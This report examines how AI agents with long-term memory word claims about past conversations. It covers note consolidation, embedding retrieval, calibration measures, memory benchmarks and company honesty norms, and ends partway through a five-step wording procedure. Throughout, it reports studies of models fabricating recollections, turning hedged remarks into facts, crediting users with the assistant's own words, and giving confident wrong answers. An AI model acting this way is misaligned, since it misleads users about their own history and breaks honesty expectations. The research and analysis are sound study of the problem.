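# How AI agents should match claims about past conversations to the evidence in memory

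## How an agent comes to make claims about past conversations

Conversational agents such as ChatGPT and Claude are programs that answer people in ordinary language. Each runs on a large language model, a system that takes in text and produces a likely continuation. Early products started every conversation with no record of earlier ones. Many now have long-term memory, meaning the software saves material from conversations and uses it in later ones. ChatGPT got its first version of memory in April 2024, according to *Dreaming*, OpenAI's 2026 account of the feature.

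Memory lets an agent make recollection claims, which are statements about what someone said or did in an earlier conversation, or about what the user is like, based on such conversations. Examples are "you told me last month that you were changing jobs" and "you don't like crowded restaurants". Some recollection claims repeat the user's words, some are conclusions the system drew from those words, and some are false. An agent can state all three with the same confidence, and a user who has forgotten the original conversation can't easily tell them apart. How an agent should word such claims, and when it should make them at all, depends a good deal on how the system produces them.

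### Notes for a model that does not change

A model almost never gets to know a user the way an acquaintance would, as Loomba and Leong (2026) explain to a law firm's clients in *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Chat*. A model consists of billions of numbers, called parameters, which are set during training and don't change when a user chats with it. The prompt, which is the text the model receives before it writes a reply, varies. Even within a single conversation, the application typically sends the earlier messages, or a summary of them, along with each new one. Long-term memory extends this method across conversations. The software finds some saved text and puts it in the prompt.

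*Learning to Remember*, a survey by Han, Yu and colleagues (2026), separates memory outside the model, in text files, databases or graphs, from memory inside it, in its parameters or internal states. Memory inside the model is harder to inspect and edit, and the survey rates it weakest for auditing and deletion. Saved text has the advantage that someone can open it and ask where a sentence came from.

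### From a remark in March to a reply in September

Suppose that in March a user says, "I think my sister might move to Lisbon in June." The system saves the note "User's sister is moving to Lisbon." In September the user asks, "What do you know about my sister?" The system goes from the remark to the reply in four steps: it writes a note, stores it, retrieves it and answers.

Designs differ most in how they write to memory. A system can copy each turn of the conversation word for word into a verbatim log, or it can use consolidation, in which a model rewrites the conversation into short standalone notes. *Thinking Ahead* (2026) describes a system that does both. A language model extracts short facts about the user, adds or updates them every few sessions, and merges related ones once 50 new facts have accumulated. The system also keeps the full dated conversations but never searches them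 when a question comes in. In such a system, the March sentence would still be stored, but the September prompt would contain only the note.

Consolidation can also continue long after a conversation ends. ChatGPT's saved memories were originally notes that the model took during a chat, usually after a strong cue such as "remember that". Since April 2025, a background process has also built up memory from the chat history. OpenAI gives an example of how the 2026 version updates a memory after a trip: "You're going to Singapore in July" becomes "You went to Singapore in July 2026". This keeps the agent from treating an old trip as a future one. But the same kind of update could turn the Lisbon note into "User's sister moved to Lisbon" just because June has passed, even though nobody has told the system that she went.

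*Fidelity Before Structure* (An, 2026) measures how much rewriting loses by using one question-answering pipeline and changing only what went into the store. One version stored the transcript word for word in overlapping chunks of 512 characters. In the other, a model read the transcript 40 turns at a time and extracted typed notes, such as decisions, key facts, reminders and relationships. On LoCoMo, a set of long machine-generated conversations with questions about them, the pipeline answered 43.9% of questions correctly with the chunks and 28.0% with the notes. On LongMemEval-S, which has longer histories, it answered 67.4% correctly with the chunks and 45.4% with the notes.

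An's example of this loss is a programmer's request, "Please use type hints everywhere", which a summary turns into "the user prefers type hints". The summary drops "everywhere", much as "might" is dropped from the Lisbon remark. Hedges, words such as "probably" or "I think" that weaken a claim, seem to be easily lost in summaries, as Kwon (2026) also found in *Manufactured Confidence*.

An's experiment used older models, GPT-4o and its smaller version, but the gap remained when An tried a stronger model for the extraction, and no later model can recover a word that was left out when the notes were written. However, notes clearly did better on an artificial test, with a pass rate of 81% against about 25% for verbatim chunks. Each fact planted in that test was already shaped like a note, and the questions combined two or three of them. Verbatim chunks also led to worse abstention, which means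 declining to answer when the evidence is too weak. A verbatim log therefore gives the agent better evidence but doesn't guarantee that the agent handles it well.

Whatever the system writes goes into the memory store, the saved material it can search. An item may include a date, a speaker and a link to the original message, or it may be only a sentence. The date, speaker and link are part of the item's provenance, the record of who said something, when, in what words, and how it changed before it was stored.

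Retrieval usually works by comparing meanings as numbers. A separate, smaller model turns each text into an embedding, a long list of numbers, in such a way that texts with related meanings get lists that point in similar directions. When the user asks about the sister, the system embeds the question $q$ and compares it with every stored item $m$ by cosine similarity:

$$\operatorname{sim}(q,m)=\frac{e(q)\cdot e(m)}{\lVert e(q)\rVert\,\lVert e(m)\rVert}$$

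Here $e(q)$ and $e(m)$ are the two embeddings, and the result is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. *Causal Memory Policy* (2026) uses this formula with embeddings of 384 numbers each. The system then takes the $k$ items with the highest scores, a method called top-$k$ retrieval. In *CALMem* (2026), $k$ is 5 by default, and the system first drops every item that scores below 0.4. Without a cut-off like this, a top-$k$ search always returns $k$ items if the store has that many, so a question about a brother the user has never mentioned may well return the note about the sister.

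Products give agents access to past conversations in different ways. In 2025 the security blog Embrace The Red found that ChatGPT's saved memories were included, with timestamps, in the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before the user's first message, so the agent didn't need to search for them. Claude had no ready-made notes at that time. When the programmer Simon Willison asked it to list its tools in September 2025, it listed two for memory, one to search past conversations and one to fetch recent ones. Both returned the raw chats. Anthropic, which makes Claude, says on its help page that such a search appears in the conversation as a tool call, so the user can at least see that the agent looked something up.

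In the last step, the model writes an answer using the question and the retrieved text. In *Causal Memory Policy*, it receives only the question and the memory texts, without dates, speakers or scores. An's pipeline also gives it turn numbers and session dates. This engineering choice greatly affects what a careful reply can contain.

In September the agent might reply, "Your sister is moving to Lisbon." This is a flat reply that matches the note almost word for word, but it turns a guess into a plan and presents a plan for last June as if it were still ahead. The agent might instead reply, "You told me your sister had found a flat in Lisbon and couldn't wait to go." That is a fabricated recollection, a claim with no support in any earlier conversation, which some papers call confabulation. Language models are very good at supplying the sort of detail that goes with a move, such as the flat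 and the excitement.

A well-supported reply would be "In March you said you thought your sister might move to Lisbon in June. I have nothing later than that, so I don't know whether she did." An agent that receives only the note could write this only by luck, because the note lacks the month of the conversation, the month of the move and both hedges. The most it could honestly say is something like "I have a note that your sister is moving to Lisbon, but no date for it."

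The agent can also make the opposite error. If the search misses the note, the agent may reply that the user has never mentioned a sister. This is a false denial, which means saying that something never came up when it did, or that the agent has no memory of it when it is in the store.

### What a claim can rest on

The three replies about Lisbon differ in what stands behind them. There are four possibilities.

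| Basis | A claim in September | What happened earlier |
|---|---|---|
| The user's words | "You thought your sister might move to Lisbon." | The user said so in March. |
| The assistant's own earlier words | "You said she should start looking for a flat in April." | The assistant gave that advice. The user did not respond to it. |
| An inference | "Your sister lives in Lisbon now." | The user mentioned a possible move, and June has passed. |
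| Nothing | "Your sister has found a flat near the river." | Nobody ever mentioned a flat near the river. |

A stated fact is something the user said explicitly, and an inference is something the system concluded from what the user said. *When Memory Becomes Authority* (2026) gives a rule for a model that traces notes back to their origin. The model should credit a user message when the user states or explicitly endorses the *complete* claim, and a message that supports only part of the claim is a poor choice. By that standard, the note "User's sister is moving to Lisbon" is an inference, even though the user did mention the sister and Lisbon, because the March sentence establishes only that the user thought a move was possible. The note's wording doesn't show that the system inferred the rest.

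Under the same rules, the task is to find the source of a claim, not to check its truth. "You said your sister might move" can be accurate even if the sister never planned to move and the user misunderstood a phone call. An agent with a good log can be nearly certain about what the user said without knowing whether it is true.

A memory without inferences would be of little use. Most people who have mentioned a gluten allergy want an agent to take it into account when it suggests restaurants. But a bad inference causes problems when the system saves it as a fact. Loomba and Leong imagine a user with a gluten allergy who asks for a bakery for a friend who loves sponge cake. The memory system concludes that the user can eat gluten again, and this error affects later recommendations without anyone noticing.

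Text in an agent's prompt can shape its claims about past conversations without being evidence for them. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of ways to trace what agents do, stresses this distinction between influence and support. An engineer who logs which notes went into a prompt knows what could have influenced the reply, but someone has to compare the notes with the reply to determine whether they support it.

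### How people tell the origins of memories apart

People have the same sorting problem, which psychologists have studied for decades. Someone may be unsure whether they took a pill or only thought about taking it, or whether a friend told them something or they assumed it. *Source Monitoring* (Johnson, Hashtroudi and Lindsay, 1993) sets out a framework for how people answer such questions. It starts from the premise that a memory has no label giving its origin, so people infer the origin from the memory's qualities, usually without noticing.

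*Monitoring what is real*, a later study of such judgments, lists the kinds of evidence: details of time and place, sensory details such as colour or pitch, meaning and emotion, and traces of one's own thinking. Someone who remembers the sound of a news story but no pictures will probably conclude that they heard it on the radio. Memories of real events tend to have more sensory detail than memories of imagined ones, which tend to have more traces of the effort of imagining. But the two overlap, and a vivid dream can be mistaken for a real event.

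Most of these judgments are quick. People slow down, look for more evidence and reason about it when a mistake would have serious consequences, according to Johnson and Mitchell's encyclopedia entry *Source Monitoring*. A person may clearly remember Frank talking to Paul at a party, and then recall that Frank was out of town that week. The entry also describes a 1970s experiment that is very similar to the Lisbon note. People heard a sentence about a man who dropped a delicate glass pitcher on the floor, and afterwards they often remembered hearing that he *broke* it. They had reasonably inferred this while listening and later took it for part of the sentence.

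Unlike human memory, on this account, software can label every item with its speaker and date, with very little overhead. But if the designers leave the labels off, the agent is worse off than a person, because a consolidated note has no tone of voice and no trace of the reasoning behind it. A sentence from the user, one from the assistant and one that the system inferred can all end up as "User's sister is...", and the agent then has no way to tell them apart.

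One recent experiment suggests that models are not reliable at this sorting even when the conversation is available. In *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models*, Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard (2026) gave six open models a task from human memory research. In some trials the model received a pair of words and had to repeat the second, and in others it received one word and had to make up the second. It then had to judge whether the second word was its own or came from outside. When the question came right after the word, the models recognised their own words every time. When it came only after a whole block of trials, and without feedback on their answers, they correctly identified about 76% of the words from outside but only 38% of their own, which is worse than guessing between the two answers.

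In that delayed test, after controlling for other factors, the models' stated confidence did not depend on whether they were right. Which model was answering mattered far more. The models were fairly small and are now dated, and random word pairs are very different from a conversation about someone's sister. But the mistake is the same as the one in the table's second row, where the assistant's advice is later attributed to the user.

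### Calibration

If an agent is going to express more confidence in some recollection claims than in others, there has to be a way to check whether the confidence is deserved. Calibration is the match between stated confidence and the share of claims that prove right. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, give the usual illustration: of 100 predictions that each have a confidence of 0.8, 80 should be correct. To measure how far a system falls short of this, they group its $n$ predictions into bins $B_1,\dots,B_M$ by confidence and compute the expected calibration error:

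$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\operatorname{acc}(B_m)-\operatorname{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

In each bin, $\operatorname{acc}$ is the share of correct predictions and $\operatorname{conf}$ is the average confidence. The formula weights the gap between them by the bin's share of all predictions.

Suppose an agent makes 100 recollection claims. It makes 60 of them with a confidence of 0.9, and 45 of those are right, which is 75%. It makes the other 40 with a confidence of 0.6, and 26 of those are right, or 65%. Then

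$$\mathrm{ECE}=\frac{60}{100}\,|0.75-0.9|+\frac{40}{100}\,|0.65-0.6|=0.09+0.02=0.11$$

This agent is overconfident in its strong claims and slightly underconfident in its weak ones. The formula adds the sizes of the two errors, so they don't cancel out.

A low calibration error doesn't show that an agent's confidence separates right claims from wrong ones. The agent in the example was right 71 times out of 100. If it had given every claim a confidence of 0.71, its calibration error would have been zero, but the user would not have known which claims to doubt. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) makes this point and therefore also reports discrimination, the degree to which right answers get higher confidence than wrong ones. One measure of discrimination is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right claim has a higher confidence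 than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Constant confidence gives an AUROC of 0.5, the same as guessing. The agent in the example gets about 0.56, so its two levels of confidence give only a little information about which claims are right.

Scoring recollection claims also requires deciding what makes a claim right. "Your sister is moving to Lisbon" can be scored against the sister's actual plans or against what the user said in March, and the results may differ. A published calibration figure for a memory system means little unless readers know which standard was used.

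### Three numbers that are easy to confuse

A system with memory already computes a cosine similarity for every note it retrieves, but that number does not work as a measure of confidence, for two reasons.

The scale of cosine scores is arbitrary. Tacheny (2026), in *What Does a Cosine of 0.8 Mean?*, compared the cosines from six embedding models with people's ratings, from 0 to 1, of how similar pairs of sentences were. Pairs with a cosine of 0.8 had an average human rating of 0.763 with one model and 0.189 with another. A cut-off of 0.8 let through 17.5% of the pairs with one model and 84.5% with another. All six models put the pairs in roughly the right order, so the scores are fine for ranking notes. Tacheny also shows how to fit a curve that converts each model's cosines into human ratings, so that the same number means about the same thing for every model.

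Even after that correction, the number still measures resemblance. "User's sister is moving to Lisbon" closely matches a question about the sister, and it would match just as closely if the system had made it up. An agent needs retrieval confidence, which is how strongly the retrieved material supports a particular recollection claim. The same text can support some claims much better than others. The March sentence, retrieved in full, is equally similar to the question whichever claim the agent makes, but it is excellent support for "you thought she might move", weak support for "she is moving" and no support at all for "she has found a flat".

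Retrieval confidence is useful to the extent that it tracks the probability that a claim is right, which is the accuracy side of the calibration formula. To estimate that probability, someone has to check a set of claims against the log, because a single reply is not enough.

The user sees the agent's confidence in its wording, such as "you said", "I think you said" or "you may have mentioned". A language model generates these phrases the same way it generates other text, and nothing in the pipeline ties them to the strength of the evidence unless someone builds that connection. In *Causal Memory Policy*, the model that answers does not even receive the similarity scores. When an agent with that design replies "I think your sister is moving to Lisbon", the "I think" could repeat the doubt the user expressed in March, if the retrieved text still includes it. If the prompt contains only the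 consolidated note, the "I think" is more likely to be a habit of phrasing.

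## Where false recollections arise and how often

An agent can get the sister in Lisbon wrong at any step between the March remark and the September reply. Most tests of memory don't show which step failed, because they score only the reply. *LongMemEval* (2024), one of the benchmarks An used, is a test of this kind with 500 questions. *Is Complex Agentic Memory Always Needed?* (2026) explains that each question comes with its own history of dated chats between a user and an assistant. The questions ask for things the user or the assistant said, for facts that have changed, and for answers that combine several sessions.

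The benchmark also tests abstention. According to *DeferMem* (2026), 30 of the questions contain a false premise. For example, one might ask when the user's brother moved, although the history mentions only a sister. A language model grades the replies. Under its instructions, which *HEAMS* (2026) reprints, a reply passes if it identifies the question as unanswerable, for instance by noting that the history contains something related but not the thing asked for. The original grader, GPT-4o, agreed with human experts slightly less well on these questions than on most others, because there are many ways to decline.

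Only 30 of the 500 questions (6%) require the agent to abstain, so an agent that never abstained could still score 94%. On the other 470, an invented answer and an honest "I don't remember" both count as wrong. *Beyond Recall* (2026) reports that published scores for memory systems range from 68% to 85%, but these scores don't show how many of the wrong answers were false recollections and how many were false denials.

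### Errors that enter the store

In *HaluMem*, Chen, Niu and colleagues (2026) separately scored how well systems extracted information to save, updated it, and answered questions. They invented 20 users with careers, illnesses, friendships and changing tastes, then used a language model to turn the events of their lives into conversations. This gave them nearly 15,000 annotated memories to compare with what each system had saved after each session. Eight people checked memories and questions from about half of the sessions and judged 95.7% correct.

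The researchers tested six memory systems (programs that developers attach to a language model), including Mem0, MemOS and Memobase. They could score extraction for only five because Zep had no way to list what it had saved from a session. Across those five, the accuracy of the saved entries ranged from 32.3% to 61.9%. It ranged from 25.6% to 46.0% in a longer version of the test, which padded each user's conversations to about a million tokens (words or pieces of words) with irrelevant mathematics and trivia.

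Most of the incorrect entries matched none of the benchmark's annotated memories. In the shorter version of the benchmark, entries that did match one were right 86% to 92% of the time. But MemOS saved 71,793 entries in that version, almost five times as many as the benchmark lists, and the published figures imply that the unmatched entries were only about 14% accurate. Systems also recorded the opposite of important things users had said. In one example, a user says a new fascination with parrots has made them reconsider their earlier dislike, and the system saves "Dislikes parrots".

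The systems also saved only 14.6% to 74.1% of the memories they should have, and each missing memory could lead an agent to deny something the user did say. MemOS had the best recall and gave the most correct answers. Several people worked on both HaluMem and MemOS, so its lead deserves some caution, but they probably had little reason to make their own system look as unreliable as it does here.

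*MEMGUARD* (Ha, Kim and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes invented memory entries, which have no basis in the conversation, from inferences stored as fact. It gives a made-up example of each. In the invented entry, the store contains "User is a senior PM at Google", but the user never mentions a job. In the inference, the store contains "User has anxiety disorder" after the user says "I've been stressed at work lately". A borderline entry counts as an inference if any remark, however distant, could have prompted it.

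The difference matters to a user who asks where a claim came from. A system with good provenance could show the remark about stress behind the anxiety disorder claim, and the user would see that the note overstated it. The system would have no remark to show for the job at Google. Ha and colleagues also have a class for real facts that lose important details when written to memory, as when a user who carries an EpiPen for a shellfish allergy becomes "mildly sensitive to shellfish". Consolidation that removes hedges causes the opposite error, making a note stronger than the remark.

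Bad notes tend to go with wrong answers, though it's harder to show that they cause them. Spencer (2026), in *Ground Truth First*, used a program to script the lives of invented users before generating their chats and emails, so the right answers were known in advance. For 11 of these users, Spencer compared the script with the notes stored by two note-writing methods. When the store had lost or distorted the fact behind a question, the system missed the question 24.2% of the time, compared with 1.6% when the fact was intact. Even the better method lost or distorted about 15% of the facts.

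Some facts may be hard both to write down and to answer questions about, which would produce the same pattern. One model both checked the notes and graded the answers, so its quirks could have affected both. But a fifteenfold difference is large enough that bad notes probably account for a good part of it.

### Things that only the assistant said

HaluMem tests whether a system saves claims that came only from the assistant. In its conversations, the assistant sometimes mentions something false but plausible about the user, and the user doesn't confirm it. In one example, the assistant says it remembers that the user's friends Linda and Mark were supportive. The user thanks it and then talks about Linda and Joseph. The system should save Joseph, but it saves Mark.

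There are 2,648 of these distractors. Chen and colleagues call the share that a system leaves out its false memory resistance:

$$\mathrm{FMR}=\frac{N_{\text{miss}}}{N_D}$$

Here $N_D$ is the number of distractors and $N_{\text{miss}}$ is the number of those the system did not save. MemOS scored 44.9% in the shorter version, so it saved more than half of the false claims. Memobase scored 80.8%, but it also saved the fewest true memories of the five systems. In the longer version, Mem0's graph-based variant scored 88.4% but saved only 2.2% of what it should have. A system that saved nothing would score 100%, so the measure means little without recall.

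Once "Mark supported the user" is saved in memory without a label for who said it, the agent can easily tell the user "you mentioned that Mark supported you", even if the user never said so. Careful retrieval won't prevent this, because the note exists and is relevant.

The damage this does depends on how often assistants make unsupported claims about users. In *The Personalization Mirage*, Sun, Zhang and Sheng (2026) gave 12 models three remarks from each of 150 invented users and asked for six kinds of personal text, such as a dating profile and a birthday gift suggestion. Another model then sorted 143,616 claims about the users into four classes.

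| Class | What the user had revealed | Claim |
|---|---|---|
| Grounded | Rock climbing last weekend was amazing. | The user enjoys rock climbing. |
| Reasonable | The user was still watching anime at 4 a.m. | The user might be a night owl. |
| Stereotyped | The user is a software engineer. | The user's apartment has a modern, functional design. |
| Fabricated | The user goes climbing and has a cat. | The user wants to meet someone who shares a passion for adventure. |

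Even the grounded example goes slightly beyond its evidence, because it turns one good weekend into a general liking. In this report's terms, the middle two classes are both inferences, but the reasonable one is based on something this user did, while the stereotyped one is based on what people assume about software engineers.

Depending on the model, 35% to 49% of claims were stereotyped or fabricated. On average, 31.1% were fabricated, 10.5% were stereotyped and 25.9% were grounded. A person who labelled 400 of the claims without seeing the judging model's labels agreed with them 95% of the time on whether a claim was acceptable.

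Some of the tasks almost require invention, so these figures don't measure how often false recollections occur in ordinary conversation. In descriptions of the user's home, 57.8% of the claims were stereotyped or fabricated, compared with 27.0% for the birthday gift task. A writer with only three casual remarks about work, climbing and a cat would have to make up some achievements to produce a convincing letter of recommendation. The scoring counted claims as unsupported even when the task required them.

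The same models did far better when the researchers asked them to list what they could infer from the three remarks. The grading model found only 0.7% to 4.6% of their claims incorrect. This suggests the models can often tell a sound inference from a bad one but don't apply the distinction when writing a dating profile.

Asking a model to check its own text helps somewhat. Sun and colleagues tested whether each model's self-check could pick out which of its texts had more unsupported claims, and the AUROC ranged from 0.58 to 0.83. But the models whose self-checks found the fewest unsupported claims tended to make the most. With only 12 models, the size of that correlation is very uncertain. Still, it's a reason not to choose a model for a memory system by how few errors it finds in its own work.

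If the system saves such guesses, they can accumulate. In a small pilot, Sun and colleagues had each model keep a profile of two invented users over eight rounds of conversation. GPT-5.5's profiles grew from an average of 18.5 inferred attributes to 125, while GPT-5.4-nano's stayed at about 15. Sun and colleagues had instructed the models to keep earlier entries unless a new message contradicted them, which partly explains the growth. But GPT-5.5 kept "urban professional lifestyle" for a user who later described visiting a big city for fun for the first time, even though the instructions would have allowed it to remove that entry.

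### Updates and searches that go wrong

A correct note can become false when the user's life changes. In HaluMem's shorter version, the six systems made between 5.2% and 62.1% of the updates they should have. Their rates of wrong updates were below 2%, but Chen and colleagues warn that this is little reassurance, because the systems had often failed to save the original fact and so had nothing to update.

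In one example, a user's health improves to "good" and then worsens to "poor", but the memory store still lists it as "good". An agent relying on that note could truthfully say "you told me a while ago that your health had improved", but not "you're in good health".

An update can also delete a fact that is still true. In Spencer's tests, one system stored a permanent allergy under the user's current state of health, and when the user caught a cold, the system replaced the allergy with the cold. The agent might then plan a dinner without accounting for the allergy.

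A search can miss a record that is still in the store. One of Spencer's systems kept every record and retrieved the ones most similar to the question. Its accuracy on questions about the oldest material fell from 88.9% after three weeks to 70.4% after nine, because newer records on similar subjects had pushed the old ones out of the results. An agent that reported only what its search returned would have denied conversations that took place.

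A search can also bring back the wrong person's facts. *MemFail* (Garg, Song and colleagues, 2026) tests for this error by giving memory systems an essay about Yuki Tanaka, who can't eat shellfish, and then asking whether Noah Brooks eats it. The correct answer is that there is no information about Noah Brooks.

Ha and colleagues estimated how much each step contributes. They took 300 wrong answers to LoCoMo questions and had GPT-5.2 trace each one to a step. They attributed 63.8% of the errors to retrieval when the conversation contained the answer, and 97.7% to writing when it didn't and the agent should have abstained. People who checked a sample agreed with 93% of the detailed labels.

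The 97.7% is probably too high. For an unanswerable question, the procedure first checks whether any entry in the store, even a loosely related one, could plausibly have led to the answer. It considers retrieval and answering only if there is no such entry. But everything the system retrieves is also in the store, so a retrieval error can be counted as a writing error. In an example from Ha and colleagues, someone asks for a user's blood type, the search returns notes about exercise and a medical check-up, and the model answers "O+". They call this a retrieval error, but a generous judge at the first step could trace the answer to the check-up note and classify it as a writing error.

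For answerable questions, the procedure runs in the opposite direction, starting with the retrieved text, so the two percentages aren't directly comparable. The finding that retrieval causes many errors on answerable questions seems fairly reliable. The procedure attributes nearly all the rest to writing, but that result depends a lot on the order of the steps.

### Wrong answers from good evidence

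Across both versions of HaluMem, the systems gave wrong or fabricated answers to 15% to 30% of the questions. In the shorter version, they left another 18% to 35% unanswered because of missing memories, and the best system answered 67.2% correctly. All of them used GPT-4o, now an old model, to write the answers.

The mix of questions also affects these rates. Nearly half of the 3,467 questions are about something the user never mentioned or include a false statement about the user. These questions test whether an agent will affirm a false memory. The systems did comparatively well on both kinds and worst on questions that required reasoning in several steps, tracking changes, or applying what they knew to a new situation.

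Bad notes and bad searches do not seem to cause all the wrong answers. Ha and colleagues built MEMGUARD, a memory system that keeps facts, events and instructions in separate stores. On HaluMem's shorter version, its extraction accuracy was 89.5%, compared with the earlier best of 61.9%, and its searches found the needed memories about 90% of the time. Yet 16.3% of its answers were still wrong or fabricated, slightly more than the 15.2% for MemOS.

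The comparison is loose because Ha and colleagues used a smaller answering model and a different judge. When they repeated the extraction test with GPT-4o on a fifth of the data, accuracy was 74.5%. But by either figure, the store was much cleaner, while the answers were not clearly more truthful.

In *Conversational Hallucination Drift*, Rajeshkanna and Sivadhanushya studied what happens after retrieval. They ran the 500 LongMemEval questions through a system based on Qwen3-32B, an open model. Three people independently labelled the results, with very high agreement. The labels included omission, where the model responds that it couldn't find the answer, and confabulation. Confabulation occurred even when the right answer was in the model's prompt. Better search can reduce omissions, but it can't fix wrong answers given when the search has already found the right one.

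The study's system answered only 24.9% of the questions correctly, far below the published range for memory systems, so the study is a poor guide to how often a stronger system would make things up. It is still good evidence that models sometimes do so even with the answer in front of them.

Garg and colleagues tested four memory systems with GPT-5 mini as the answering model and found that the model usually used the right memories correctly when they reached the prompt. But the test conversations typically ranged from a few sentences to a short essay, and the questions were designed to make the memory systems fail at an earlier step. A model has more chances to make mistakes when its prompt is full of half-relevant notes from months of conversation.

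Even with a stronger model, the rate of false recollections depends heavily on what the memory system puts in the prompt. *From Relevant Memories to Sufficient Evidence* (2026) checked Claude Opus 4.5's answers to 240 LoCoMo questions with four memory systems. The share of answers that contradicted the source conversation was 2.4% with one system and 17.7% with another. Across the four systems, the agent abstained in only 0.7% to 7.1% of cases.

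Spencer's main experiment shows how the remaining errors change when memory improves. It covered six invented users over nine weeks. At each of three points, Claude Haiku 4.5 answered 108 questions three times with each memory system, for 972 answers per system. The most accurate system combined a permanent store, which recorded where each fact came from, with a summary and a separate search for each question. The least accurate was the similarity search that stopped finding old material.

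The best system gave 132 wrong answers. In 124 of them (93.9% of its wrong answers and 12.8% of all its answers), it stated a wrong specific, such as an incorrect date or name, and in the other 8 it abstained. The similarity search gave 263 wrong answers, of which 165 (62.7%) were wrong specifics and 98 were abstentions. Spencer counted abstentions only among answers the judge had marked wrong, so these figures exclude any justified refusals. Many of the counted abstentions were probably false denials.

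The best system made 90 fewer mistaken abstentions than the worst (8 versus 98) but only 41 fewer wrong specifics (124 versus 165). It was right more often, but when it was wrong, it hardly ever gave the user a reason to doubt the answer.

The first judge was Claude Sonnet 5, made by the same company as the answering model. Spencer then had DeepSeek v3.2 regrade all the answers, and it was much stricter.

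| System | Judge | Correct | Wrong specifics, of all answers | Wrong specifics, of wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most accurate | Claude Sonnet 5 | 86.4% | 12.8% | 93.9% |
| Most accurate | DeepSeek v3.2 | 72.4% | 23.6% | 85.4% |
| Similarity search | Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.9% | 17.0% | 62.7% |
| Similarity search | DeepSeek v3.2 | 61.8% | 23.9% | 62.5% |

The second judge's ratings confirmed that the best system's errors were more often confident than the other system's. But the best system no longer had a clear advantage in the overall rate of wrong specifics, which was almost the same for both. By this count, all of the best system's gain came from answering where the other had abstained.

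Spencer's users are synthetic and tidier than real people. A single, fairly small model wrote all the answers in the experiment, and another model might abstain much more often. The program that separated abstentions from wrong specifics looked for phrases such as "don't know", and nobody has checked its labels against human judgments. It would count "I don't know the exact date, but it was in June" as an abstention even if June was wrong, so it may have missed some wrong specifics.

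Spencer also tried putting each user's entire history in the prompt, so that bad notes or failed searches could not cause errors. By the stricter judge's count, 18.1% of the answers still gave wrong specifics. The rate for the other systems was 23% to 24%, and some of those errors thus seem to come from the answering model itself. Only a better model or a check at answer time could prevent them.

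## The view that wording should match the strength of the evidence

Before wording a claim about a past conversation, the agent could check what evidence it has for the claim. It can reply "you said" if it has the user's exact sentence, but should use weaker wording if it has only a vague note.

The argument for this view starts from ordinary conversation. A friend who says "you told me your sister was moving" implies that they remember being told. "You told me your sister was moving, but I have no idea whether you did" sounds absurd, and philosophers such as Timothy Williamson take the oddness of such sentences as a sign that people who assert something flatly present themselves as knowing it. Some languages mark the source of a claim in their grammar. Turkish has one past-tense ending for events the speaker witnessed and another for events the speaker heard about or inferred. English speakers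 have to add words such as "apparently" or "I gathered".

On this view, an unqualified claim based on weak evidence misleads the user even if it is true. Suppose the system holds only an undated note about a sister and Lisbon, and the agent replies, "You told me your sister was moving to Lisbon." If the user did say so, the agent guessed correctly. But the user now has a reason to think the agent keeps good records, and will probably believe its next claim, which may be about something nobody mentioned.

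### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask of their models

Both companies have written norms that support this view, though neither has a rule about the phrase "you told me". *Claude's Constitution* (written mainly by Askell and Carlsmith), a statement of values that Anthropic uses in training Claude, says Claude should have calibrated uncertainty based on evidence and avoid conveying more or less confidence than it has. It also rules out creating false impressions through technically true statements or misleading implicature, which is what a sentence suggests without stating it. "You told me about your sister's move to Lisbon" could create such an impression, because the user did talk about a move but the wording suggests that it was settled.

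Calibration requires an agent's wording to match its confidence and its confidence to match the evidence, and an agent can meet one demand without the other. If a user says their sister might move to Lisbon, but the agent stores the note "User's sister is moving to Lisbon", it may later be quite confident in the note and state the move as fact. Its wording would then match its confidence but still be stronger than the evidence.

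OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave. The current version, dated October 29, 2026, is built around five values, according to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that one is honesty and transparency, which includes being truthful about what the model is uncertain about. A new subsection covers memories and earlier conversations. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) summarises the advice on context: the model should use a user's history without overgeneralising from it or letting it override the details of a request, and should work it in silently or naturally where possible.

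The warning about overgeneralising fits the view well, but silent use of memory is harder to reconcile with it. If an agent suggests Christmas flights to Lisbon because of the note about the sister, it doesn't claim to remember anything, so there is no wording to weaken, and the user gets no chance to explain that the sister stayed at home. This hardly matters for a restaurant tip, but when a doubtful memory changes the advice in an important way, someone who holds this view would probably want the agent to mention the memory.

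OpenAI also dropped most of its detailed rules on style, and Cornelißen (2026), in *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*, reports that style should now depend more on what users prefer. The choice between "you said" and "I gathered" is partly a matter of style, but it also indicates how the agent learned something, so a user's request for a brisk tone doesn't justify presenting guesses as quotations.

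An earlier version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) gives an example of a claim that is stronger than its evidence. A user gets dizzy when standing up too quickly and asks what is wrong. OpenAI marks the reply "You have orthostatic hypotension" as a violation and prefers one that names this as the typical cause among several. The rule behind the example concerns medical advice, but a memory system that saved "User has orthostatic hypotension" after the same message would make the same mistake, and the agent could repeat it for months.

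Norms like these describe the companies' aims. As Cornelißen notes, OpenAI concedes that its production models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec", and Askell and Carlsmith admit something similar about Claude. *SpecEval* (2025), which evaluates whether models follow such documents, also describes significant gaps between what developers promise and what their models do.

### From evidence to wording

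As a procedure, the view comes to five steps.

1. Find the basis of the claim. The agent looks for the words behind it and checks whether they came from the user, from the assistant or from an inference. If there is nothing behind the claim, the agent should drop it, because no hedge can turn an invention into a memory.
2. Judge the support for each part. "Your sister is moving to Lisbon in June" makes claims about a person, a plan, a place and a date. The store may support the person and the place well and the plan badly.
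3. Choose the verb. "You said" is for the user's own words and "I suggested" for the assistant's. "I have a note that" suits a consolidated note whose original wording is gone, and "I gathered" suits an inference. "I may be mixing this up" is for cases where the agent can't tell whether the memory belongs to this person or this subject at all.
4. Choose how specific to be. The agent can leave out a detail that it can't support and keep the rest.
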